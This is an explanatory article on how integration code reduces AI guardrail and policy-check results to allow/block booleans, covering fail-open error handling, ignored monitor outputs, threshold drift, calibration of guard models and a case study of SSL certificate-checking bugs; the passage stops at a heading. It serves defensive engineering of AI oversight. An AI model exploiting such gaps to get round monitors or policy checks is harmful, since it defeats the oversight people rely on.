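# How integration code reduces graded AI safety decisions to allow or block

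## What does a safety decision contain, and where does it lose its meaning?

Applications that use AI models often run automatic safety checks. For example, a classifier scores text for hate speech or violence, and a policy engine compares a command proposed by an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) with an organisation's rules. Each check returns a safety signal, meaning everything it reports about a request or action: a verdict such as allow, block or ask a person, along with any categories, scores, reasons, conditions and errors. The integration code, or glue code, that connects the check to the application often reduces this signal to allow or block. This reduction, called flattening, is partly unavoidable because a program must either run a command or not, but it does damage when the discarded information would have changed the outcome.

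### One deletion, followed through the code

Suppose an agent is tidying a software project and proposes to delete a directory. Before running the command, the application sends it to a policy check, which returns this:

```
verdict:     ask                  (a person should decide)
category:    destructive_action
confidence:  0.6
obligation:  log_request
```

The developer needs something to put in an `if` statement, and writes a helper function:

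```python
def is_safe(action):
    return policy.check(action).verdict != "deny"
```

"Ask" is not "deny", so the function returns True and the agent deletes the directory. Nobody sees the request, and no log records it. A more cautious developer writes `== "allow"` instead. The function then returns False and the agent stops without asking anyone, even if the directory held only temporary files that anyone would have agreed to delete. Both versions would pass a quick test with one permitted command and one forbidden one. Later code can't repair either version, because a function with two possible results can't distinguish three verdicts.

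The policy check here is the decision point, the component that works out the verdict. The branch of the program that runs or withholds the command is the enforcement point. Both terms are older than AI agents. They appear in OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), an industry standard for access rules, and in the draft of its successor, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts the enforcement point between the agent and every tool, where it can stop a payment or a message even when the agent was allowed to read the data behind it.

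The helper function is integration code. If its developer published it as a library, with the policy engine hidden behind `is_safe`, it would also be a wrapper, which is a library that hides another library or service behind a simpler or uniform interface. The check as a whole is a guardrail, a check on a model's inputs, outputs or actions that runs outside the model's own reasoning. A guardrail may depend on a lot of surrounding software. Liao (2026) points out in *Monitor-Validity Failures* that it may read tool-call arguments, generated files or the results of other detectors before it blocks anything.

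Real products come close to the deletion case. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets users attach checks called "hooks" to the agent's actions, and the worked example in its documentation is a hook that stops a recursive delete command. Such a hook can return allow, deny, ask or defer, where "defer" pauses the agent so that the program running it can collect an answer and resume later. Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, has three verdicts: allow, deny and ask the user. Its documentation, *Policy engine*, also opens with a rule against recursive deletion.

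### The parts of the signal

| Part | What it holds | In the deletion case |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | What should happen | Ask a person |
| Category | The kind of harm or rule at issue | Destructive action |
| Score | A number or level, meaningless until one knows what it measures | 0.6 |
| Severity | How bad the harm would be | Missing |
| Confidence | How sure the check is of its classification | 0.6 |
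| Reason | An explanation for a person or for the model | Missing |
| Obligation | A condition that the enforcement point must carry out | Log the request |
| No decision reached | A report that the check failed, or that no rule applied | Does not arise |

Designers disagree about how many verdicts an agent needs. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) has Allow, Deny and Approve, together with an ordered set of obligations such as audit logging and notification. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) adds "modify" and writes the policy decision as a function:

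$$\pi(I, a, c, x, s) \rightarrow \{allow, deny, modify, approve\} \times \Omega$$

A safety decision takes as inputs the intent, the actor and its authority, the requested tool or provider, the context and the state of the system. Its output is one of four outcomes together with a set of obligations Ω, which may be empty. "Allow, and log it" is therefore a single decision, and code that keeps only the outcome loses the obligation to log.

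The word "approve" can mislead because its meaning differs between systems. In both of these designs, it means that someone must approve the action before it runs. In Claude Code, it is an outdated term for "allow". A developer who copied "approve" from either design into Claude Code would turn a request for human review into permission.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes six outcomes besides allow and deny: pause, escalate, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it, or roll it back. Tallam argues that agents need these because existing policy engines produce only Boolean (true or false) output. That claim is too broad for access control in general, since an XACML decision can be Permit, Deny, Indeterminate or NotApplicable, and may come with obligations and "advice", which is supplementary information.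 But even when an engine returns this extra detail, it is lost if the next function returns only a Boolean.

The last two XACML results both mean that no decision was reached. Indeterminate means that the decision point could not complete its evaluation, and NotApplicable means that no policy covered the request. The Claude Code counterpart to NotApplicable is a hook that finishes normally and prints nothing. The command then goes on to the ordinary permission rules, and Anthropic warns that the lack of output does not count as approval. Missing fields need similar care in refusals, where a model or its safety classifier declines a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* states that a refusal's category can be permanently empty and that the refusal still stands.

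A reason matters because the agent can act on it. When a Claude Code hook denies a command, the model receives the explanation. A Gemini CLI rule can include a message for the same purpose, such as Google's example, "Deletion is permanent". An agent that receives this message could propose moving the files to an archive, while an agent that receives only False has to guess whether to narrow the command, ask someone or try again.

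### Probability of harm and severity of harm

The 0.6 in the deletion case is the check's estimate of the probability that the command belongs in the category "destructive action". It does not measure how much would be lost. A rule that uses only probability or only severity can rank actions in the wrong order.

Suppose one deletion has a 90% chance of destroying a file that takes ten minutes to recreate, an expected loss of nine minutes. Another has a 5% chance of destroying the only copy of data that took 2,000 hours to collect, an expected loss of 100 hours. A rule that blocks any action more than 50% likely to destroy data would block the first deletion and allow the second.

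Google's *Safety settings* compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first sentence might be rated more likely to be unsafe, while a reader might find the second more severe. The Gemini interface that this guide covers blocks content based on probability alone. Google's cloud platform scores both probability and severity for each category of harm. In a sample response in Google's *Safety and content filters*, a text gets a probability score of 0.95 for dangerous content, rated high, and a severity score of 0.43, rated medium.

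The scores used to block a response depend on where the developer sets the filter. By default, the cloud programming interface blocks a response when either its probability score or its severity score reaches the threshold. The cloud web console uses only the probability score and has no option for severity. A response with low probability and high severity is therefore blocked under the programming interface's "block only high" setting but allowed under the console's equivalent, "block few".

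Field names don't reliably show what a number measures either. Google describes the number behind its probability level as a "confidence score". Microsoft rates text from 0 to 7 by how severe the consequences of showing it would be, and can reduce that scale to 0, 2, 4 and 6. If a wrapper copies both numbers into a field called `score`, the application can no longer distinguish likelihood from severity.

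### Five kinds of loss

In each illustration below, `result` is the safety signal for the proposed deletion. The simplest loss comes from cutting a score at a threshold:

```python
result = policy.check(action)
return result.confidence < 0.8
```

Since 0.6 is below 0.8, the agent deletes the directory. The code treats an action with a confidence of 0.79 the same as one with 0.01, and it ignores the explicit verdict. Every filter that blocks automatically needs a cut-off, and how much harm the cut-off causes depends on where the developer sets it. But these two lines make an avoidable mistake by deriving a new verdict from a number when the decision point had already supplied one.

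Code can also read the verdict and still merge several values into two:

```python
result = policy.check(action)
return result.verdict in ("allow", "ask")
```

Some products merge verdicts deliberately. Gemini CLI treats "ask the user" as "deny" when it runs without an interactive session, which is sensible if nobody is there to reply. In Docker's agent software, the user's chosen safety mode overrides "ask" rules written by an agent's author, and the restricted mode turns them into allow or deny without a prompt. Docker and Google document this behaviour, so a developer can plan for it. A helper function like the one above usually has no such documentation, and its name, `is_safe`, is misleading.

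An error can pass for a verdict too:

```python
try: return policy.check(action).verdict != "deny"
except Exception: return True
```

If the policy service is down, this code reports that the deletion is safe. It is fail-open, meaning it lets the action proceed when the check breaks or gives no answer. Replacing `True` with `False` makes it fail-closed, so that a broken check stops the action. Claude Code's hooks are fail-open by default on most events, so a mistyped file path can leave a policy hook that never runs. Setting a hook's `onFailure` option to "block" reverses that. Failing closed is safer for an irreversible deletion, but the rest of the program still gets the same `False` whether a rule forbade the command or a server timed out, and the right response to a timeout may be to try again.

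A developer can handle the verdict correctly and still drop the condition attached to it:

```python
if ask_person(action):
    run(action)
```

Here a person does get the question and the agent obeys the answer, but the obligation to log the request is lost. This can easily happen with Rampart, a small tool that adds policy rules to coding agents, because its "ask" prompts leave no record of the user's answer unless the policy's author turns on an audit option. Without that record, someone investigating later may be unable to find out who approved the deletion. With other obligations the harm is immediate. If the decision was "allow, after removing the customers' names" and the code keeps only "allow", the data goes out with the names still in it.

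In the OASIS mailing list discussion *XACML 3.0 Obligations*, a contributor quotes XACML's requirement that conforming enforcement points deny access unless they understand and can discharge every obligation. Under that rule, the deletion could not go ahead while the logging system was down, even if a person had approved it.

The last kind of loss is the most complete. The program computes the verdict and never reads it:

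```python
result = policy.check(action)
run(action)
```

This mistake can be hard to spot in review when several layers of software separate the two lines. Liao reproduced a case in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding guardrails to language-model applications. A detector that searches text for forbidden patterns found a match and returned `is_match=true`. The framework still let the output through because nothing connected that field to the decision to block, so a better detector would not have helped. After the maintainers added the connection, the framework blocked the same test text.

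Liao confirmed 18 failures, across 11 groups of software projects, in which safety evidence was lost on its way to a decision, and 14 of them reached a point of enforcement. The 18 failures include evidence that never reached the monitor and monitor results that the framework ignored. The problem therefore recurs in unrelated projects, but the count can't be used to estimate how common it is, because Liao chose cases that could be reproduced exactly.

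### Errors in both directions

Flattening can make decisions too strict as well as too lenient, as the two versions of `is_safe` show. Rampart's documentation describes a real example. The tool's "ask" verdict brings up a prompt in current versions of Claude Code, but it becomes a block in Cline, another coding agent. Versions of Claude Code before 2.0 may treat it as "allow". The same policy rule can therefore block a harmless clean-up on one machine and allow a destructive one on another.

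Tallam argues that indiscriminate blocking destroys an agent's usefulness, just as indiscriminate permission destroys its safety. Safety checks also make mistakes, and Anthropic acknowledges that benign cybersecurity work can trigger the classifier for cyber harm. An application that keeps the harm category can send such a request to someone who knows the field, while one that keeps only "blocked" treats a security engineer the same way as an attacker.

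Developers also tend to notice a wrongly blocked action sooner than a wrongly permitted one. A developer whose agent won't clear a temporary folder finds out within minutes, and the easiest fix is to loosen the helper function. A wrongly permitted action can go unnoticed because, in the failures Liao studied, the application kept running and the monitor was still in place. Everyday use therefore probably pushes integration code towards permitting too much, though this is an inference and Liao did not measure it.

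## How much is lost when a graded signal becomes a yes or no?

The value of the missing detail depends on what the application could have done with it, and decision theory offers a way to measure that value. Each action has one loss if the request is harmful and another if it is harmless. A sensible rule is to pick the action with the lowest expected loss, which is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability.

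### A worked example

Suppose that allowing a harmful request costs 100, blocking a harmless one costs 5, and sending a request to a human reviewer costs 1 and settles the case. Correct decisions to allow or block cost nothing. If the probability of harm is $p$, the expected costs are:

$$\text{allow: } 100p \qquad \text{block: } 5(1-p) \qquad \text{review: } 1$$

Allowing has the lowest expected loss when $100p$ is below 1, which means $p$ is below 0.01. Blocking has the lowest when $5(1-p)$ is below 1, which means $p$ is above 0.8. Everything in between should go to the reviewer. If there is no reviewer, allowing and blocking have equal expected loss at $p = 5/105$, or about 0.048.

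The next example has 10,000 requests in three groups and assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate. The table gives the expected loss for each group when every request in it is treated the same way.

| Requests | Probability of harm | Allow all | Block all | Review all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.001 | 900 | 44,955 | 9,000 |
| 900 | 0.1 | 9,000 | 4,050 | 900 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 9,000 | 50 | 100 |

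With all three actions available, the application allows the first group, reviews the second and blocks the third, for a total loss of 1,850. If it can only allow or block, its best threshold is about 0.048, which blocks the second group and raises the total loss to 5,000. If the developer leaves the threshold at a default of 0.5, the application allows the second group and the total loss is 9,950.

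The two `is_safe` functions from the deletion case produce these same losses when the decision point uses the right thresholds and returns "ask" for the middle group. The version that tests `!= "deny"` allows that group, for a loss of 9,950. The version that tests `== "allow"` blocks it, for a loss of 5,000. Both versions use the same classifier and policy, and differ only in this comparison.

### The third action

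The engineer C. K. Chow analysed this third action in 1970, for pattern-recognition machines that could decline to classify an input when they were too unsure of it. His "reject option" treats all errors as equally costly. With unequal costs, write $M$ for the cost of a missed harm, $F$ for the cost of a false alarm and $r$ for the cost of review. Review is then best when

$$\frac{r}{M} < p < 1 - \frac{r}{F}$$

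This band exists only if $r$ is less than $MF/(M+F)$, which is about 4.76 in the example. At $r = 5$, asking for a review would never be the best choice.

Some policy engines for agents already have two cut-offs. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) describes one that approves actions with a risk score of 39 or below, denies them at 70 or above and escalates the rest. The paper calls these numbers engineering choices and tests how much they matter by moving them up to ten points either way. Stricter settings turned approvals into escalations, never into denials. But the test had only 20 cases and didn't account for the downside of escalating, so it can't show that 39 and 70 are the right cut-offs.

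The least realistic assumption in the example is that review always leads to the right decision. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) warns that a threshold tuned only to avoid machine error trains people to approve prompts without reading them. Blocking a request in the middle group has an expected loss of 4.5. If the reviewer approves every harmless request but also a fraction $m$ of the harmful ones, review has an expected loss of $1 + 10m$. The two are equal at $m = 0.35$, so review is no better than blocking when the reviewer misses about a third of the harmful requests.

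### Why a boolean can't beat the score behind it

Let $S$ be the score and $B = f(S)$ a boolean computed from it. An application that has $S$ can compute $B$ and follow any rule based on it. The best rule based on the score therefore does at least as well as the best rule based on the boolean, however the application weighs different errors.

David Blackwell proved a much more general version of this in 1951. He compared "experiments", meaning sources of evidence about an unknown fact. One experiment ranks above another if someone could produce the second by processing the results of the first, perhaps adding noise, without further information about the fact. Blackwell showed that this is possible exactly when the first experiment is at least as useful as the second in every decision problem.

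The ordering is only partial. A boolean cut at 0.048 and one cut at 0.5 can't be ranked against each other, because neither can be computed from the other. Callers who differ in how they weigh wrongly allowing against wrongly blocking will prefer different thresholds, so a vendor who publishes a boolean can't choose one that suits them all.

The theorem shows that the score is never worse, but not how much better it is. In the worked example, suppose the application keeps its reviewer but receives only the boolean cut at 0.048. It allows the 9,000 unflagged requests and reviews the 1,000 flagged ones, for a total of 1,900, which is only 50 more than with the score. Losing the reviewer while keeping the score adds 3,150. A boolean cut at 0.5 is much worse, because it mixes the middle group with the 9,000 nearly harmless requests. The average probability of harm in that mixture is exactly 0.01,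 so the total is 9,950 whether the application allows everything in it or sends everything in it to the reviewer.

Callers often cannot get the graded signal because, as Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) note in *CorrectGuard*, commercial guardrails often expose only discrete decisions. They trained separate models to estimate whether a guardrail's decision was correct, and accepted only the decisions that scored well. With three open guardrails standing in for commercial ones, the best settings kept between 37.5% and 52% of decisions at an error rate of 15%. This doesn't contradict Blackwell, because the added models used the original input, or a representation of it, which held evidence that the guardrail's decision did not.

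### When the classifier is down

During an outage the application has no score and must treat every request alike. On average, 189 of the 10,000 requests in the three groups are harmful, so a random request has a 0.0189 probability of harm. The average loss per request is then 1.89 for allowing it, 4.91 for blocking it and 1 for reviewing it. Review is still the best choice if there are enough people to review all 10,000 requests instead of 900. If there aren't, allowing every request (failing open) leads to less than half the loss of blocking every request (failing closed).

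In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) proposes that an agent should stop whenever a mandatory check fails or returns no answer, but warns that this policy can itself do harm through delayed care, denied service and downtime.

The calculation assumes that requests during an outage look like requests at any other time. An attacker who can cause the outage breaks that assumption by choosing what to send while the check is down. With the values used here, blocking has the lower expected loss once harmful requests exceed about 4.8% of the traffic, which would take about 300 harmful requests added to the original 10,000. The calculation also uses an average $M$, although $M$ varies between actions. It is very different for a tool that deletes the only copy of some data than for one that reads a web page, so an application may need to fail closed for the first and open for the second.

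### Calibration

So far we have assumed that the classifier's scores are true probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The thresholds of 0.01 and 0.8 make sense only for calibrated scores.

Suppose the classifier reports 0.005 for the 900 requests whose real probability of harm is 0.1. It still ranks the three groups correctly, but the three-action rule now allows the middle group instead of reviewing it. The cost rises from 1,850 to 9,950, the same as with the careless default.

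The usual measure of this problem is the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions $n_m$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_m - \mathrm{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

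Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, for nine guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Across 12 benchmarks, the models tended to be overconfident. The lowest average errors were 14.4% for users' prompts and 11.4% for models' responses. Newer models can do better. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, reports an error of 4.3% for a guard that reads text and images and returns a single probability, and 1.5% after adjusting one parameter.

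Na also tested a Chow-style rule on this guard. When the guard referred the least confident half of its cases onward, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. A developer can choose to refer a smaller share because this guard's scores are spread out. For a competing guard that writes out its reasoning before deciding, 99.8% of scores were zero or one. Developers don't have that choice with such scores, and a field called `score` can therefore contain little more information than a boolean.

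Accuracy is a poor guide to which guards have usable scores. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the strongest classifiers in its comparison, had less reliable confidence estimates than the new guard it proposes. Calibration also tends to fail on unfamiliar material. Faulkner and colleagues found that the best correctness estimates in their experiments were off by about 20 percentage points on datasets held back from training, but still ranked decisions usefully. They advise choosing cut-offs from measured error rates rather than reading the scores as probabilities.

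### Thresholds that stop fitting

A threshold fits one version of one classifier. *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!* (2020) documented this in a popular image-labelling service before guardrails for language models existed. Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues sent the same 6,680 images to the service every eight days between November 2018 and March 2019. The labels for 331 images changed, although the programming interface did not and the release notes contained little about this. Those images had 1,054 changes in confidence larger than 0.01, with an average increase of almost 0.1.

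In a fictional example, a developer named Pam builds a fall detector for a care home using an image-labelling service. Staff check uncertain cases by hand, and Pam sets the range of scores that counts as uncertain so that they can keep up. Three months later, although Pam's code hasn't changed, the service starts labelling some people "child" instead of "person", and the staff have too many cases to check. The proposed remedy is an intermediary that regularly sends the service a fixed set of test images and returns an explicit error to the application when the answers have shifted too far.

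*Threshy* (Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues, 2020), by the same researchers, presents a tool for choosing thresholds from test data and the consequences of different mistakes. To show why 0.5 is a bad default, the paper plots the scores from two spam filters. Safe emails cluster around 0.12 in the first filter and around 0.65 in the second. Code that treats anything above 0.5 as spam would work with the first filter but throw away good mail with the second.

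Guard models have the same problem. A reported confidence of 0.9 means something different in each of the three successive versions of Llama Guard that Liu and colleagues tested. On one set of harmful prompts, the versions' calibration errors were 68.1%, 30.3% and 8.8%, while on another benchmark the error rose from 9.0% to 13.9%.

A guard's threshold can become unsuitable even when the guard stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze it, and then replaced the language model with an updated version. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one comparison, the probe instead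 missed more harmful prompts, with detection falling from 73.8% to 36.5%.

In both cases the probe still ranked prompts almost as well as before. AUROC, the usual measure of ranking, is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. It changed by less than 0.006 in every comparison, so a team that monitored only AUROC would not have noticed the problem.

The effect of such a shift on the total cost depends on its direction. If the traffic in the worked example behaved like these test prompts, the first update would leave the total roughly level, at between 11,000 and 12,000, because the probe also caught twice as many harmful requests. The second would raise it from about 5,400 to about 12,000. The first result is possible because nobody derived the 1% target from these costs.

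The repair takes little work. Shire and Kim kept the harmless prompts that had set the original threshold, scored them again with the updated model and chose a new cut-off. In the nine comparisons where they report this repair, the false-alarm rate returned to within 2% of its target, with no new labelling. But a new cut-off can't restore detection that the update has actually destroyed. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such a loss by adding noise to a toxicity classifier's inputs. The classifier's ranking fell to chance, while its average confidence only dropped from 0.85 to 0.73. The noise was artificial, and the real updates above did less damage, but the result is a good reason not to rely on average confidence to detect such failures.

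False alarm rates can also change with traffic, even when the version of every model is pinned. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set a threshold that raised no false alarms on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models. With new request templates and document formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's legitimate replies and 35.9% of the other's. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate produced rates of 5.1% and 6.0% on held-out images from the same benchmark, but 19.5% and 17.4% on another one.

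If an application stores the scores, its developers can work out how a different threshold would have affected last month's traffic. If it stores only booleans, they have to rerun every request, which requires the original requests and the old model.

### Boolean blindness

A boolean leaves out more than probability. In *Boolean Blindness* (2011), the computer scientist Robert Harper, writing as Abstract Type, objected that a boolean carries only its own value, so a programmer has to remember where it came from to use it.

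*Bool is not...safe?!* (Silva, 2018) explains the argument with a list. A program can take the first element of a list only if there is one, so it first tests whether the list is empty. The test returns a boolean with no connection to the list, so the programmer must remember which list was tested and which answer meant "go ahead". *Conjuring Types from the Ether* (2021) describes a programmer who had forgotten what the answer meant. A checking function returned true, and its name didn't show whether true meant success. Harper preferred a test whose "not empty" answer includes the first element, so that the program receives the evidence along with the answer.

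`is_safe(action)` can return True because a rule allowed the action, because no rule applied to it, because a person approved it, or because the policy service was down and an error handler returned True. Later code may need to know which of these happened, for example to decide whether the same approval covers the agent's next command, but the boolean doesn't record it. The boolean doesn't identify the action either, so if the agent edits the command after the check, the code still has the True returned for the original version.

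Zabolotnii tested this last problem in 18 short scenarios that he wrote himself. His full design ties each approval to the exact versions of the input, context and rules that the reviewer saw, and it handled all 18 as specified. A variant that kept approvals after the context or policy had changed handled 13. The scenarios check a specification and can't give a failure rate for real systems, but they isolate the error of treating an approval that was valid when someone gave it as permission for something else.

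### When nothing is lost

*Boolean blindness* (2025), a later essay with the same title, states the rule more mildly, saying to keep the information unless there is a good reason to discard it. The boolean is enough when the caller can only allow or block and the threshold matches the caller's losses from wrong decisions. In the worked example, every request above 0.048 should be blocked, whether its probability is 0.1 or 0.9. With only those two actions, an application loses 5,000 whether it has the full score or just the boolean.

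Zabolotnii compared a rule that refuses an action if any one check fails with a rule that adds up weighted risk signals and refuses above a threshold. With weights and a threshold from a vendor's published example, the weighted sum let through 56 of 63 cases that called for a block and all 24 that called for human review. With better weights and a threshold chosen in hindsight, it made the same decision as the first rule in every case. Both rules also let through the same 35 of 79 bad actions in a set that another company's model had written without seeing the checks. No detector had caught those 35 actions, so neither rule had a signal to act on.

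The explanation that comes with a verdict can also be less informative than it appears. When Na had the reasoning guard rewrite its explanation from scratch, the verdict changed in only 2.5% of text cases. The explanation may therefore not be what produced the verdict, and an application that drops it loses a readable message but perhaps little evidence.

Blackwell's result also assumes that the caller uses the score well. A careless developer can do better with a boolean. Comparing the raw score with 0.5 leads to a loss of 9,950, while using a boolean from somebody who knew the loss from each type of error leads to a loss of 5,000.

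That argument is strongest when one team sets the threshold for one application. Suppose a second application uses the same boolean for the same mix of requests, but its loss from a harmful request is only 20. Its best threshold is 0.2, so it should allow the middle group, for a loss of 1,800. The boolean uses a threshold of 0.048, so the application blocks that group instead, for a loss of 4,050. Its developer couldn't detect this from the boolean alone.

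## What did failures of certificate checking show about security results in developers' hands?

Integration code mishandled security results long before AI guardrails existed. The best-documented case is certificate checking, which lets a program confirm that it has reached the right server before it sends a password or card number. In 2012 and 2013, two research groups attacked the connections of real applications to see how developers had handled these checks.

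A certificate is a signed file that ties a server's host name to an encryption key. The server sends it at the start of a connection that uses SSL or its successor TLS, the protocols that encrypt most internet traffic. The connecting program, called the client, then has four main things to check. A chain of signatures must lead from the certificate to an authority the client already trusts. The host name must match the server the client meant to reach. The certificate must not have expired, and the authority must not have revoked it, for example because someone stole the key. If the client skips either of the first two checks, anyone who controls the network in between, such as the owner of a malicious Wi-Fi access point, can pose as the server and decrypt the traffic.

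### An attack with three certificates

Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues (2012), in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, tested mostly software other than web browsers. They diverted each program's connections to their own server, which presented three certificates that the program should reject. The first had the right host name but was self-signed, so no authority had vouched for it. The second was self-signed and had the wrong name. The third came from a trusted authority but was for an unrelated domain. A program that accepted the first was not checking the chain of trust, and one that accepted the third was not checking the host name. When a program connected anyway, the researchers read its source code or decompiled it to find out why.

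The programs that connected included Amazon's library for managing cloud servers, payment kits from Amazon and PayPal, and the Android app of Chase, a large American bank. Most payment modules for four popular shopping carts also failed, as did the messaging programs Trillian and AIM. In each case, an attacker on the network could have collected passwords or customers' card details. The paper lists failures but doesn't count the programs that passed, so we can't calculate a failure rate from it.

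The SSL libraries underneath these programs were mostly correct. Georgiev and colleagues put most of the blame on the libraries' interfaces, which exposed low-level details of the protocol and left application developers to assemble a secure connection from them. Java's standard SSL library, for example, offered several ways to connect, some of which checked the host name. The lowest-level one skipped this check without raising an error if a particular text field was empty, as it was by default. A warning about this was buried in the reference guide.

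Trillian used OpenSSL, a popular SSL library. OpenSSL's connection function reports success even when the certificate is bad, unless the developer sets a certain flag. It stores the result of the certificate check, and the application must call a second function to read it. Trillian neither set the flag nor called the second function. A developer who computes a policy verdict and never reads it makes the same mistake.

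The code underneath the Rackspace app for managing cloud servers had an on-screen switch for certificate checking, but the app never displayed it. The switch therefore kept the value zero that the programming language assigns to new variables, which left checking off.

Some failures had little to do with confusing interfaces. Chase's developers had replaced the standard check with code that returned before reaching the real check. The researchers guessed that this was a temporary development measure that ended up in the released app. Edge (2012), in *Holes discovered in SSL certificate validation*, argued that application developers shared the blame, because testing with a few bad certificates is easy and would have exposed most of these faults.

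In a comment under Edge's article, the maintainer of a Perl SSL library defended leaving host name checks to the application. The rules for matching names differ between web, directory and mail protocols, and the SSL library may not know which host the application asked for. The maintainer still came to accept that a library should make the check easy, and reduced it to choosing a named scheme such as "http" or "ldap". In nabla-c0d3's *Certificate Validation with OpenSSL* (2012), a security consultant complained that OpenSSL then had no function for checking host names, so every application had to write its own.

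### One missing check, many programs

A developer who used a higher-level library might never see any of these interfaces. Apache HttpClient, a Java library for fetching web data, was a wrapper around the low-level Java interface that skipped the name check. Version 3 did not add a check of its own. Other libraries used HttpClient, and applications used those libraries in turn:

```
Amazon's cloud server tools
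  └─ XFire, a web-services library
       └─ Apache HttpClient 3.1        (no host-name check)
            └─ Java's low-level SSL    (leaves the check to its caller)
```

Each layer relied on the one below it to check the name on the certificate, and none did. Georgiev and colleagues traced the same fault through another library, Axis, into several of PayPal's Java payment kits. Weberknecht, a separate wrapper with the same omission, passed the fault to Pusher, an Android messaging library, and to every app built on Pusher. To fix the problem, an application developer would first have had to find it three layers down in somebody else's code.

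Fixing the wrapper didn't fix the programs built on it. HttpClient 4 checked host names, but it was a major redesign, and both XFire and Axis's successor, Axis 2, still shipped with version 3 several years later. The new check also rejected some valid certificates because it mishandled wildcards, which let one certificate cover several host names.

### Three values that looked like two

curl is a tool for transferring data over the internet, and its library, libcurl, is part of a great many other programs. Unlike Java's low-level interface, it checked both the chain and the host name by default. Developers broke it by trying to switch on a check that was already on.

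Two similarly named libcurl options control the checks. `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER` turns the check of the signature chain on or off. `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` controls the host name check and had three settings in 2012. A value of 0 turned the check off, and 2, the default, required the name to match the server. A value of 1, meant for debugging, required the certificate to contain a name but accepted any name.

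Amazon's payment kit for PHP, a language for web applications, set the two options like this:

```php
curl_setopt($curlHandle, CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER, true);
curl_setopt($curlHandle, CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST, true);
```

The first line works as it appears to. In the second line, PHP converts `true` to 1, which replaces the safe default of 2, and libcurl stops comparing names. An attacker with a genuine certificate for any domain could then impersonate Amazon's payment server. Deleting the second line would have made the connection secure.

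PayPal introduced the same bug while repairing a worse one. An earlier version of one of its payment kits set both options to `FALSE`. The version released in April 2012 changed both to `TRUE`, so it checked the chain but still not the name. The change would have looked like a complete fix to a reviewer comparing the two versions.

Georgiev and colleagues called the interface "almost perversely bad". Curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2012), complained on the project's mailing list that the researchers had written a paper instead of sending a bug report or a patch. In his blog post *libcurl claimed to be dangerous* (2012), he added that nobody had objected to the option in more than ten years. Betts (2012) asked whether misusing a library was the library's fault or the user's, and thought the correct use was clear. Koeroo (2012) praised curl's strict defaults and said trouble began when developers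 exposed its advanced options.

Ghedini (2012), who maintained curl for the Linux distribution Debian, downloaded two of the shopping carts from the paper and found that neither passed `TRUE` for the host name. This didn't answer the paper's criticism, which attributed that mistake to Amazon's and PayPal's kits. Its main criticism of the shopping carts was that they turned off the check on the certificate chain, and Ghedini did find one that did this.

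Horowitz (2012) thought the short answer was that people should read the manual, but also proposed making 1 behave like 2 and moving the debugging setting to an arbitrary number, such as 27934, that nobody would choose by accident. Stenberg objected that developers would start writing 1 because it worked, and their programs would then be insecure on any computer with an older libcurl. He proposed rejecting 1 with an error, so that developers had to write 2, which was safe in every version.

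A caller who hadn't read the manual might not check for errors either, as Horowitz pointed out. Stenberg replied that this would do no harm, because the rejected value would leave the default of 2 in place. The new interface therefore protected a developer who made both mistakes. It shipped in version 7.28.1 on 20 November 2012, less than a month after the criticism. The option's history, as curl's manual now records it, has a further step:

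| Value | Up to 7.28.0 | 7.28.1 to 7.65.3 | From 7.66.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Name ignored | Name ignored | Name ignored |
| 1 or `TRUE` | Any name accepted | Error, setting unchanged | Name must match |
| 2 (default) | Name must match | Name must match | Name must match |

Within a month of the 2012 change, blueness (2012) reported that PHP was cutting characters off the beginning of web pages. PHP has a function that sets a list of curl options and stops at the first error, so when libcurl rejected the 1, PHP skipped the rest of the list. One of the skipped options would have put the page's HTTP header at the start of the result. The script, which was written to remove that header, deleted part of the page instead. PHP's developers responded by converting `TRUE` to 2 on new versions of libcurl and keeping the insecure 1 on older versions, with a notice in both cases.

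Ghedini didn't want to ship Debian's users a release that he knew would break programs. Stenberg replied on the list (2012) that any breakage would most likely reveal an application that had been insecure all along. He was probably right about most programs, but such a failure can be hard to interpret. In the PHP case, the symptom was a truncated web page, which doesn't suggest a problem with certificates.

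The documentation took longer to fix than the code. In March 2019, hanno (2019) reported that PHP's manual still described 1 as a working setting with its old meaning. Version 7.66.0 of curl, released later that year, made the change Horowitz had suggested in 2012. Stenberg's objection presumably mattered much less by then, since fewer computers still ran a libcurl from before the ban.

### An error that counted as success

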